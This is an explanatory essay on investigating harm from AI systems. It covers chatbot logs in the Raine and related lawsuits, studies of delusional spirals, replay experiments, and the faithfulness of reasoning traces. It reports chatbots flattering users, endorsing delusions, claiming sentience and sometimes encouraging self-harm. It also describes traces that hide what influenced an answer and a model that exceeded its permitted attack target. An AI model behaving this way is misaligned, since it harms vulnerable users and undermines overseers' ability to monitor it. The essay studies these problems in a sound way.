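Reports on medical software often contain too little information to reconstruct a timeline. In the United States, makers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the reports for roughly 950 devices with AI functions that the FDA cleared or approved between 2010 and 2023. It concluded that the reporting system is not good enough to assess whether such devices are safe and effective.

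A report normally names the device and its maker, gives dates, classifies the event as a malfunction, injury or death, and describes it in a few sentences. This works reasonably well for a leaking pump, but Babic and colleagues point out that AI software can fail in ways these reports aren't designed to record. For example, it may become less accurate because a hospital's patients differ from those in the training data, even though no part of the device is broken.

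Suppose a program that reads scans fails to flag a tumour, and a doctor finds it a year later. To reconstruct what happened, investigators would need the original scan, the software version, the score the program gave the scan and the threshold for an alert. They would also need to know whether the doctor who read the original scan looked at it before or after seeing the program's result. A report that the device "missed a lesion" contains none of this, and often nobody files even that, because a missed tumour may look like an ordinary diagnostic error.

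### The strike on a school in Minab

Outsiders have no records for the deadliest recent event in which people suspect AI played a part. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. The US military was using Palantir's Maven system to help choose targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and notes that the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any,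 Claude had played. To determine whether AI contributed, an investigator would need records showing when someone last updated the entry for the building, whether the software recommended it as a target, what the person who approved the strike saw, and how long that person had to decide.

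## Assessing psychological harm

Investigators assessing psychological harm have to work out what state a person was in, often months later and sometimes after the person has died, and how much a chatbot contributed to it. They first examine the person's health before, during and after the chatbot use. They then obtain the complete conversations, label the contents using a written scheme, and compare them with other events in the person's life.

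### The person's state before, during and after use

Investigators can easily overlook what a person's mental health was like before they used a chatbot. Depression and psychosis often begin in the teens and twenties, so some young people will fall ill soon after they start using a chatbot even if the chatbot played no part. Investigators should establish when the use began and when it became heavy, then collect what other people wrote before those dates, such as medical notes, prescriptions, school attendance records and messages from friends. These are more reliable than memories because nobody wrote them with the chatbot in mind.

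Interviews with the person and their family provide some of the missing information. Interviewers should ask about sleep, work and friendships before they mention the chatbot, because once people have an explanation, they tend to change their memories to fit it.

Clinicians also use validated scales, which are questionnaires that researchers have checked against diagnoses or other measures. On the PHQ-9, for example, people rate how often nine symptoms of depression have bothered them over the past two weeks, which gives a score from 0 to 27. An interviewer can use the Columbia scale for suicidal thoughts and the PANSS for psychosis. Most scales measure the present or the recent past, so investigators can learn very little from a PHQ-9 completed today about how someone felt last spring. They can search the medical notes for old scores, since many clinics use the PHQ-9 routinely.

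The times of messages sent during the period of use are useful even without their content. Someone who writes to a chatbot until four every morning is losing sleep, and lost sleep can trigger mania in people prone to it. The chatbot might then have contributed to an illness even if every reply was harmless.

If the symptoms eased once the person stopped using the AI, that is weaker evidence that the AI caused them than it looks, because people often stop when they enter hospital, where they also start medication, sleep properly and see their families.

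### Psychological autopsy

If the person has died, investigators can carry out a psychological autopsy. They interview relatives, friends, teachers and clinicians, read records, and reconstruct the person's mental state in the weeks and months before death. Psychologists in Los Angeles developed the method in the 1950s to help the coroner decide whether unclear deaths were suicides. Researchers later used it to study risk factors by comparing people who died by suicide with people who did not.

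The method has well-known weaknesses. The people interviewed know about the death and are looking for a reason, so they may remember ordinary sadness as a warning or forget signs they feel guilty about missing. Parents often don't know what a teenager was thinking. Interviewers also know the outcome, and they don't all ask the same questions. Critics doubt that anyone can reliably diagnose a dead person from relatives' answers. A lawsuit makes these problems worse, because the relatives may be plaintiffs and each side pays its own expert.

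A chat log helps because the person wrote their messages at the time, without knowing how things would end. But the chatbot's replies may have shaped how the person described their own past, and some of what people write to chatbots is fiction.

One precaution is to have one team assess the person's state from records and interviews without reading the log, while another labels the log without hearing the family's account. Anyone who reads the last messages first will probably find the earlier ones more ominous than they seemed at the time.

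### Obtaining and coding the conversations

A partial log can overstate or understate the chatbot's role, so investigators should ask for chats from all of the user's accounts, including deleted and temporary chats that survive, and for conversations with other companies' chatbots. They also need the memory settings, what the product had stored about the user on each date, and the safety flags, which show what the company could have known and when. The Raines allege that OpenAI's system repeatedly flagged their son's messages and that nobody acted.

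Few people can read months of conversation and summarize it fairly from memory, so researchers code it. They define a set of labels in writing, with examples of what does and doesn't count, and apply them to each message. At least two people should apply the labels independently, and they should settle the definitions before they see the counts.

Raters sometimes agree by chance, so researchers usually report agreement between raters as kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If two raters agree on 80% of messages and would have agreed on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

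Counting words is a poor substitute for coding a transcript. The father of 15-year-old Mathias Habib, who is suing over his son's death, said in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT. His lawsuit alleges that the chatbot introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted, according to The San Francisco Focal, which adds that the change came after Mathias mentioned a book on Marcus Aurelius. The word count can't show who raised which idea, but a coder could, by marking the first message in which each idea appears and who wrote it.

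### What the logs of 19 users contained

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) is the most detailed study of such logs so far. It covers conversations from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families linked to a chatbot. One of the 19 had died by suicide. The logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Some participants answered a public survey, others came through a support group, and some had already told their stories to the press.

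The researchers began with 53 codes and refined them to 28, some for users' messages and some for the chatbot's. There were too many messages to label by hand, so they had a Gemini model score each one from 0 to 10 for each code, with the three previous messages as context. They then checked 560 labels themselves, with three people judging each. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.613 among the people and 0.566 between the model and the human majority. These figures are respectable for such subjective judgements, but the model did very poorly on some codes. Its kappa was only 0.08, barely better than chance, on whether the chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

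The researchers read every message that the model had labelled as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 labels for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 for violent thoughts. An investigator who relied on the automatic labels would have overstated the number of messages expressing violent thoughts by more than half. Role-play was particularly difficult to assess, and a user can move from role-play to sincere belief during a conversation. One participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a character.

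The main findings were these:

- 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking;
- in 21.2% of its messages, the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient;
- in 37.5%, it attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas;
- after users expressed suicidal thoughts, it discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

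The study is less consistent on some other rates. Moore and colleagues report in one place that the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases and in another that it did so in 17%. The lower figure may be a mix-up with the 16.7% of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence. They also report sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement, in more than 80% of the chatbot's messages in one passage and more than 70% in another. Both figures depend a good deal on how they define sycophancy. One of its six codes covers replies that summarise what the user has just said, which good counsellors also do, and that code alone applied to 36.3% of the chatbot's messages.

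When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Romantic talk might keep people writing, or people who are already absorbed might be more likely to start it. The researchers call the link a correlation, but some of their wording, such as the claim that relational themes "promoted" long conversations, implies causation, which the data don't establish.

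### What self-selected logs cannot show

These 19 people volunteered because something had gone wrong, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion, so the sample can't show how common delusional spirals are. It also can't show that flattery distinguishes harmful conversations from harmless ones, because it contains no harmless ones. A chatbot that flatters everybody would produce similar figures. The logs omit many of the participants' other conversations, and the researchers had no medical records or diagnoses to compare them with.

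Researchers could address this with a comparison group, applying the same codes to people of similar age and health who used the same model just as heavily and came to no harm. OpenAI could do this with its own data. Outsiders would need something like the random sample of 20 million conversations in the newspapers' copyright case, although de-identified chats can't show what happened to the people who wrote them.

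Investigators of a single case can compare the person's chatbot conversations from different periods. If the chatbot's replies in the month before a crisis look just like its replies a year earlier, when the person was well, the replies alone are unlikely to explain the change in the person's condition.

### Putting the same messages to other models

A separate question is whether a chatbot could have answered differently. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 677 stretches of conversation, 589 of them distinct, from 18 users in the same collection. Most stretches were close to 20 messages long. Each model received the original conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply, which another model scored on 16 of the chatbot codes. Every test used the original conversation, so a model never had to build on its own earlier replies.

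| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed or implied sentience | Facilitated violence | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 85.4% | 81.1% | 14.6% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 18.1% | 3.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 9.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 0.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 24.2% | 2.8% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 6.0% | 47.4% |
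| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 56.3% | 13.2% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 4.6% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 14.9% | 37.4% |

The researchers chose stretches of conversation in which the original chatbot had clearly shown the behaviour, so the scores in the first row are high by design. The score in the last column is an average over all the user's turns in a stretch, so a model that discourages self-harm once and then talks about something else gets a low score.

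Even so, the differences between models are large. Given the same messages, GPT-4o endorsed delusions in more than one in three replies, and GPT-5.4 in about one in 80. OpenAI could therefore build a model that mostly avoids this by 2026 at the latest, and a court asking whether an earlier design was defective will want to know how much sooner it could have done so. GPT-4o also endorsed delusions more often than its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, though it was better at discouraging self-harm. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, rarely endorsed delusions but almost never discouraged self-harm, so a good score on one measure is not enough to show that a model is safe.

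Long conversations seem to weaken safeguards. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to GPT-5.4's input, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A company that tests its model only on short exchanges could miss this. The researchers did not use memory features, and using them might raise or lower the failure rate.

GPT-4o scored much lower in the test than in the original conversations, most of which had come from GPT-4o. Choosing the worst parts of the conversations would explain some of that gap, since a second attempt at an unusually bad reply will usually be milder. The test also lacked the original system prompt and any memories ChatGPT had saved about the user.

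### The Raine log, read two ways

Adam Raine's parents and OpenAI both have his ChatGPT conversations but describe them very differently. OpenAI's lawyers said that ChatGPT had directed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times", according to NDTV's *ChatGPT Not Behind Teen's Suicide*. His family said that he went from dozens of chats a day in January 2025, 1.6% of them with self-harm content, to 300 a day in April, 17% of them with such content, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI requested memorial attendee list in ChatGPT suicide lawsuit*.

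The family's count and OpenAI's could both be right. By the family's figures, about 51 chats a day in April touched on self-harm. If that rate held for the eleven days he lived that month, the total would be around 560. A hundred referrals would cover fewer than a fifth of those, even if all of them came in April, and OpenAI's figure is for the whole time he used ChatGPT. Its count of over 100 referrals is hard to assess without knowing how many messages called for one.

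The count also leaves out what else the chatbot wrote. The chatbot can give a crisis number and then supply the information the user asked for in the same reply, or refer him to help one day and respond quite differently the next. An investigator should find every message in which the user expressed suicidal thoughts and code whether the reply referred him to help, discouraged suicide, encouraged it, gave harmful information, or advised him on whether to tell his family. One reply can have several codes.

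| Claim | Who makes it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT pointed him to help more than 100 times | OpenAI | Referrals as a share of his messages about suicide, by week, and what else those replies contained |
| He had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT | OpenAI | Medical and school records from those years |
| He was taking medication that can intensify suicidal thoughts | OpenAI | Prescription and dose dates, compared with changes in the log |
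| Self-harm content rose steeply between January and April | The family | A written definition, independent raters, and a note of who raised the subject |
| ChatGPT isolated him from the people close to him | The family | Its replies about relatives, and his contact with them week by week |

Bloomberg Law reports that OpenAI's claim about earlier risk factors rests on what the 16-year-old told the chatbot. He may well have been telling the truth, but an investigator should look for a record from the time. Tech Digest's *OpenAI challenges wrongful death claim after 16-year-old's suicide* says that OpenAI relies on the sealed transcripts for its claim about medication too.

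Earlier suicidal thoughts would not clear the company. Most people who have such thoughts never die by suicide, and they may be more easily harmed by a bad reply. But earlier thoughts do make it harder to say that he would have lived without the chatbot. Other things had also gone wrong in his life. He had lost his place on the basketball team and had moved to online schooling as a health problem got worse.

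The family links the rise in self-harm content to a change in February 2025, when it says OpenAI took suicide prevention off its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to take care in risky situations. The timing fits, but a person in a deepening crisis might also write more, and more darkly, to a chatbot that hadn't changed. OpenAI's data on other users could help separate these explanations. If conversations with many suicidal users changed in the same weeks, the new instructions are a likely reason. The flattering GPT-4o update can't explain the rise, because OpenAI released it about two weeks after he died.

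OpenAI also argues that he broke its terms of use and got around warnings by giving innocent reasons for his questions. Newser's *Parents Suing Over Teen's Suicide* reports that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called this "disturbing" and accused OpenAI of blaming the boy for using a chatbot that responded as its makers had programmed it to. Such a workaround would be evidence about the system as well as the user. Investigators can use the chat log to check how often innocent reasons got him past the warnings and whether his earlier messages made his real purpose obvious.

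OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) complains that the lawsuit quoted "selective portions of his chats". The company submitted the transcripts to the court under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed. The complaint about selection is fair, but a count of referrals is also selective. Both sides could agree on a coding scheme and have independent raters apply it to the whole log. This would settle most questions about what the messages contain, but not how they affected him.

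### The request for memorial records

OpenAI has also looked for evidence outside the log. Futurism's *Blinking in Disbelief*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company asked the family for all documents about memorial services for their son, including videos, photographs, eulogies and attendance lists. The family's lawyers called the request "intentional harassment".

OpenAI's request for the funeral guest list has a legitimate question behind it. If the family argues that ChatGPT cut their son off from other people, those people are witnesses, and they may know of other causes of his distress. Above the Law's *OpenAI Asks Grieving Family For Funeral Guest List, Pictures, Videos* accepts that contacting them would make sense but doubts that a memorial service is the place to find them.

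Eulogies and a memorial guest list seem to be weak evidence of the son's state of mind. People write eulogies mostly to comfort each other, and seldom mention depression or family conflict. A guest list shows who came to the service, not who knew him well. OpenAI could ask the parents to name his close friends, teachers and doctors, then request his school and medical records. An investigator without a side in the dispute would start there, because this evidence would be better and collecting it would hurt the family less.

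### Where the Raine case stands

On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 cases against OpenAI be coordinated, including the Raines' case and one over Stein-Erik Soelberg's killing of his mother, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) calls them the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* reports that the court found they raise common questions of law and fact.

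Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the cases. In August he approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December there were 33 cases. The San Francisco Focal reports that OpenAI argues ChatGPT is a service, which would keep it outside product liability law, while the families argue that their claims concern the design of a product. The Raine case is still pending, and no court has decided whether ChatGPT contributed to Raine's death.

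Coordination could help investigators by letting experts compare logs and company records across all 33 cases. But all of these cases involve alleged harm, so, like the study of 19 users, they include no comparison group without it.

### Can it cause harm, and did it here?

In cases about harmful drugs and chemicals, courts usually ask whether this kind of exposure can cause this kind of harm in anyone (general causation) and whether it did so in this person (individual causation). A claimant normally has to show both, because a chemical that can cause cancer may not have caused this patient's cancer, and an expert can't sensibly blame a chemical that has never been shown to cause cancer.

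Base rates, meaning how often something happens anyway, make both questions hard to answer about chatbots. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and about nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT had no effect and its users had the same risk as everyone else, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide in a year, or nearly 1,400 a week. The true figure could easily be half or twice as large, because rates vary a lot by age, sex and country.

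Many of those people would have mentioned their thoughts to the chatbot. Studies have found that nearly half of people who die by suicide saw a primary-care doctor in the month before, but this alone doesn't show that doctors cause suicide. Similarly, a death soon after a conversation with a chatbot about suicide warrants investigation, but on its own is weak evidence that the chatbot caused the death.

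The same arithmetic doesn't show that ChatGPT is safe. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk by just 1%, about 720 more people would die each year, but the increase would be hard to see in national statistics, which often vary by more than that from one year to the next. A 1% reduction would save as many people and be equally hard to detect. The number of lawsuits is compatible with either an increase or a reduction of this size.

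### The probability of causation

When good studies exist, experts can use the relative risk (RR), which is the rate of harm among exposed people divided by the rate among similar unexposed people. They often use (RR − 1) / RR to estimate the probability that the exposure caused a given exposed person's harm.

Suppose 100 deaths would normally occur in a group, and 150 occur among equally many people who used a chatbot heavily. The relative risk (RR) is then 1.5. Fifty of the 150 deaths are extra, so the probability that heavy chatbot use caused any given one of the 150 is 50 / 150, or about 33%. If there were 200 deaths, the RR would be 2 and the probability 50%. Because civil courts ask what is more likely than not, some US courts have treated an RR above 2 as enough for a claimant to win on statistics alone.

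Epidemiologists object that the formula can understate causation, because it counts only the net number of extra deaths. Suppose the chatbot prevents 30 of the 100 expected deaths by pointing people to help, and causes 50 others. The total is 120, so the RR is 1.2 and the formula gives 17%, but the chatbot caused 50 of the 120 deaths, or 42%. The formula also misses deaths that the chatbot brought forward within the year. If someone dies in April who would otherwise have died in November of the same year, the yearly total is the same, even though the chatbot shortened that person's life by seven months.

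An RR can also be too high. Lonely and distressed people may use chatbots more, so heavy users would have a higher suicide rate even if chatbots had no effect. Researchers can adjust for this only to the extent that they measured people's health beforehand. Neither study by Moore and his colleagues has a comparison group, so researchers can't calculate an RR from them.

An average also leaves out what investigators know about the individual, which may be unusually detailed in chatbot cases. A person exposed to a chemical rarely has any record of what it did, but a chat log might show that a delusion first appeared in the chatbot's reply, that the user doubted it, that the chatbot dismissed the doubt, and that the user acted on the belief the next day. That sequence is much stronger evidence that the chatbot contributed to the harm than a relative risk of 1.5. If the user arrived with the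 belief fully formed and the chatbot kept suggesting they see a doctor, the log would be evidence against this, whatever the average.

### Cause, aggravating factor or coincidence

Clinical evidence is still thin. Moore and colleagues cite a review by Olsen and colleagues of a large set of psychiatric case notes, which found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have contributed to harm. The review is useful because these patients had not volunteered for a study of chatbot harm. But clinicians record only what they hear or think to ask about, so the notes could miss many cases, and a suspicion in the notes doesn't establish a cause. Moore and colleagues also cite a report by Pierre and colleagues on a single patient with new psychosis. A single case can show investigators what to look for, but not how often it happens.

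Population figures mostly describe chatbot use. Moore and colleagues collect US surveys in which 24% of adults reported using chatbots for mental health and 13% of teenagers for emotional support. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These numbers are large, but they don't show that such problems are more common among users than in the general population, where around one person in 300 has schizophrenia and roughly one US adult in 20 reports serious thoughts of suicide in a year.

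Those who think chatbots can cause psychosis point to a feedback loop: the user voices an odd idea, the chatbot agrees and embellishes it, and the user returns with a stronger version. The logs contain many exchanges like this. Simulations cited by Moore and colleagues suggest that a flattering chatbot could lead even an ideally rational user into false beliefs. That makes the mechanism plausible, but a simulated user can't develop psychosis, and a decisive experiment on vulnerable people would be unethical.

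The more cautious view is that chatbots make an existing problem worse. Some psychological models of psychosis hold that an exaggerated belief is more likely to harden into a delusion when other people validate it uncritically instead of testing it against reality. A chatbot could provide a lot of this validation because it is available all night. On this view, a diagnosis that predates the person's chatbot use doesn't rule out a contribution from the chatbot, and investigators should look for a change in how strongly the person held a belief or how much they acted on it.

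Sceptics answer that delusions have always drawn on the technology of their time. In 1919 a psychoanalyst described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them, and nobody now thinks machines had made them ill. People in crisis may write to a chatbot simply because it is available. This argument explains why delusions are about AI more convincingly than it explains the chat logs, because chatbots in those logs agree with users' delusions, which the imaginary machine of 1919 could not do.

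Chatbots may also help some people. In a randomised trial that Moore and colleagues describe, adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used a chatbot built for therapy improved more than those on a waiting list. The trial is good evidence for that chatbot, but much weaker evidence for general-purpose chatbots, which were not designed for therapy. A waiting list is also a weak comparison.

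The evidence so far is most consistent with chatbots worsening delusions in some vulnerable people. In the logs, chatbots repeatedly reinforce delusions, and models differ enough in their responses that this wasn't inevitable. It is much less certain that a chatbot can start a psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. The evidence that chatbots change the number of suicides is weaker still, and a company that could compare millions of users' conversations over time is far better placed to find out whether they do than a family with one log.

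## Testing why the system behaved as it did and how far the harm spread

A chat log can show that a chatbot agreed with a delusion, but not why. The user's earlier messages, a saved memory, a line in the system prompt and the model's training could each explain the reply, and several of these are often present at once. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished transcript is not enough to distinguish a cause from something that was merely present. The investigator has to change the suspected cause and run the system again.

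### Replay

A replay has five steps:

1. Restore the system as it was, with the same model version, system prompt, memory, documents and settings.
2. Run it unchanged many times on the recorded inputs, and count how often the harmful behaviour occurs.
3. Change one element, such as a suspect instruction, and do the same number of runs.
4. Compare the two rates.
5. Put the element back and check that the behaviour returns.

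Suppose a chatbot told a user that she was right to stop taking her medication. Its system prompt included an instruction to support users' choices, and its memory contained a note that she distrusted doctors. The investigator should rerun the conversation without the instruction, then without the note, then without both. If either is enough to produce the reply, removing only one will change little, and an investigator who stopped there would wrongly conclude that neither contributed.

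Deleting six months of messages to test their effect also makes the input much shorter, which may alter the replies by itself. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore list neutral text of the same length as one possible substitute. Another is to keep the words and change who appears to have written them. In an experiment they cite, Chen and colleagues took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented the same words as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The models then corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often.

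Agents are harder to replay because they act on things outside the model. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between stepping through the record without running the agent, rerunning the agent with the tool results recorded at the time, and rerunning it against live systems. Recorded results are usually best for finding a cause, because websites and databases will have changed since the incident and a live rerun might send the same payment twice. But if investigators change an instruction and the agent opens a page it didn't open originally, the record will have no result for that page.

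An investigator also has to check that the restoration worked. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each state several times. The restored copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. Once they saved that too, every copy matched the original. Because copies can match one another without matching the original, the investigator should compare an unchanged replay with the original recording before altering anything.

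Some failures also disappear on a second attempt without any correction. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) control for this with a placebo. They restore a failed run to the moment before a suspect action, replace the action, and let the agent continue five times. Then they do the same with the original action and subtract its success rate. If the agent succeeds four times out of five with the new action and once with the old one, they credit the correction with 60 percentage points, not 80.

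Their results are a reason not to assume that the last step caused the harm. A strong model scored 17.1 points lower when it had to place its correction at the final step than when it could choose the step. They also accept that a successful correction may not identify the earliest cause. For example, cancelling a payment at the last moment prevents the loss, but the agent may have misread the invoice an hour earlier.

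### Why the same input gives different answers

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and the software normally picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely option, so the same prompt should in principle produce the same answer every time.

Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different answers to the same request. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes sending one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen model 1,000 times at that setting. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 words or word fragments. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the responses diverged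 further after that.

The cause was mostly how busy the server was. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total. The difference rarely matters, but when two words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and everything after that word may change too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the type and number of chips can have a similar effect, especially in models that write long reasoning traces.

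Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the output, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the fastest version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. A developer could reasonably offer such a mode to investigators, though someone who reaches the model only over the internet can't switch it on. The mode might not reproduce the original reply, because that reply was generated without it.

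Some models do not allow a temperature of zero. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) used several OpenAI models to grade the same homework from 23 students five times. The gpt-5 model it used, which had a minimum temperature of 1, gave only 13% of the students the same total in all five rounds, compared with 65% for gpt-4.1 at temperature zero.

Safety behaviour varies too. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often models switched between refusing and answering the same harmful request, and found that they did so 7.8% of the time on average at temperature zero and 19.4% at temperature 1. A single test misclassified 7.6% of the requests. If a company tries a dead user's last message once and gets a referral to a crisis line, that result does little to support a claim that its model handles such messages safely.

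Rates vary much less between runs than single answers do. In *MemCode* (2026), six runs of a 1,540-question test at temperature zero gave overall scores within 0.84 percentage points of one another. Investigators should therefore measure how often a behaviour occurs rather than try to reproduce the original wording. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) warns that a hosted model's answers may shift with the time of day or week even when the settings stay the same, so investigators should also spread the runs over several days and alternate the original and changed versions.

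### How many runs are enough

If a behaviour has a 1% chance of occurring in each run, the chance that it occurs at least once in 300 runs is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. An investigator who sees no harmful reply in 300 runs can therefore say with about 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 1%.

As a rule of thumb, zero cases in *n* runs rules out rates above about 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs. That may be worth doing for a popular product, since even that rate would mean 100 harmful replies in every million similar conversations. A report that an investigator "could not reproduce" a reply should always give the number of attempts.

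Now suppose the harmful reply appears in 12 of 200 runs with the original system prompt and in 2 of 200 after the investigator deletes a suspect instruction. The rates are 6% and 1%, a difference of 5 percentage points. The usual formula for the uncertainty in that difference is

√(0.06 × 0.94 / 200 + 0.01 × 0.99 / 200) ≈ 0.018

and 1.96 times this figure, about 3.6 points, gives the margin on either side for 95% confidence. The instruction therefore probably raised the rate by somewhere between 1 and 9 points. The range excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect is still uncertain. The two remaining cases also show that the reply can occur without the instruction.

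The formula for the probability of causation also applies here. The rate was six times higher with the instruction, so the chance that the instruction produced any particular harmful reply is (6 − 1) / 6, or about 83%. But because the counts are so small, the true ratio could plausibly be from about 1.4 to 26, which puts that chance between about a quarter and 96%. More runs would narrow the range with little effort. These figures don't measure how the reply affected the person who read it.

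An investigator who tests many instructions as possible causes will also find some false ones. Out of 20 instructions that had no effect, on average one will seem to matter at the usual 5% threshold. The investigator can check any instruction that seems to matter by testing it again on a new set of runs.

### What other methods add

Replay shows whether an element matters, but the investigator first needs some idea of what to change. Four other methods can suggest changes to test, and sometimes provide evidence.

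| Method | What it can add | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading reasoning traces | Clues to what influenced an answer | The full traces, which companies often hide from users |
| Comparing versions | Whether behaviour changed with a release | Working copies of both versions |
| Training-data attribution | Training examples that may lie behind a behaviour | The weights and the training data |
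| Inspecting a model's internals | Signs of influences that the text leaves out | The weights, or supervised access to activations |

Researchers can measure how complete a model's reasoning traces are by adding a misleading hint to a question. If the model's answer changes to match the hint, they check whether the trace mentions it. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) found that when the hint had influenced the answer, the trace mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with public weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

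Traces still contain much more than the answers that users see. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young sorted 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a hint. Only the trace mentioned the hint in 55.4% of them, both the trace and the answer did in 32.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. A family with only the visible answers would therefore have seen no mention of the hint in about two-thirds of these cases. The figures are approximate because Young searched for keywords such as "professor" or "leaked", which can appear in a trace for other reasons. In an earlier comparison by Young, three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

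Reasoning traces affect answers. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted text into traces to steer models away from an element that appeared in more than 99% of their normal answers. With the more extreme insertions, the element appeared in about 26% of DeepSeek-R1's answers and in fewer than 15% of those from two Qwen models. So a trace that mentions an influence is fairly good evidence that it affected the answer, especially if the answer changes when the investigator edits that passage and lets the model continue. If the trace doesn't mention an influence, that is weak evidence that it had no effect. This evidence may also be getting weaker. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

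**Comparing versions.** Developers can turn an incident into a test and run it on older and newer models. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is strong evidence that the two models differ. How reassuring the zero is depends on the number of runs. Zero cases in 300 runs would rule out rates above about 1%, but zero in 30 would only rule out rates above about 10%. The comparison also can't show why the models differ, because a new model differs from the old one in its data, training and much else.

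**Training-data attribution** estimates how an answer would have changed if particular examples had been missing from the training data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give no error rates for it. The most direct check is to retrain the model without the suspect examples and see whether the behaviour goes away. Retraining a large model from the beginning is usually far too expensive. The check is more practical when investigators suspect the fine-tuning data, as with the planted examples in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's invented case, because the developer can repeat just that stage.

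**Model internals** can sometimes show whether a reasoning trace contributed to the answer. Boppana and colleagues, cited by Young, trained probes, which are small programs that read a model's activations, and found that models often settle on an answer early and then keep writing out reasons. An investigator who finds this should give the later reasons little weight. However, probes can be accurate on familiar material and poor on new material, as was the lie detector that Goyal and colleagues trained. Before relying on a probe, investigators should test it on known cases that closely resemble the incident. It also helps to alter the activations in question and see whether the behaviour changes, which follows the same logic as a replay.

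### The flattering GPT-4o update

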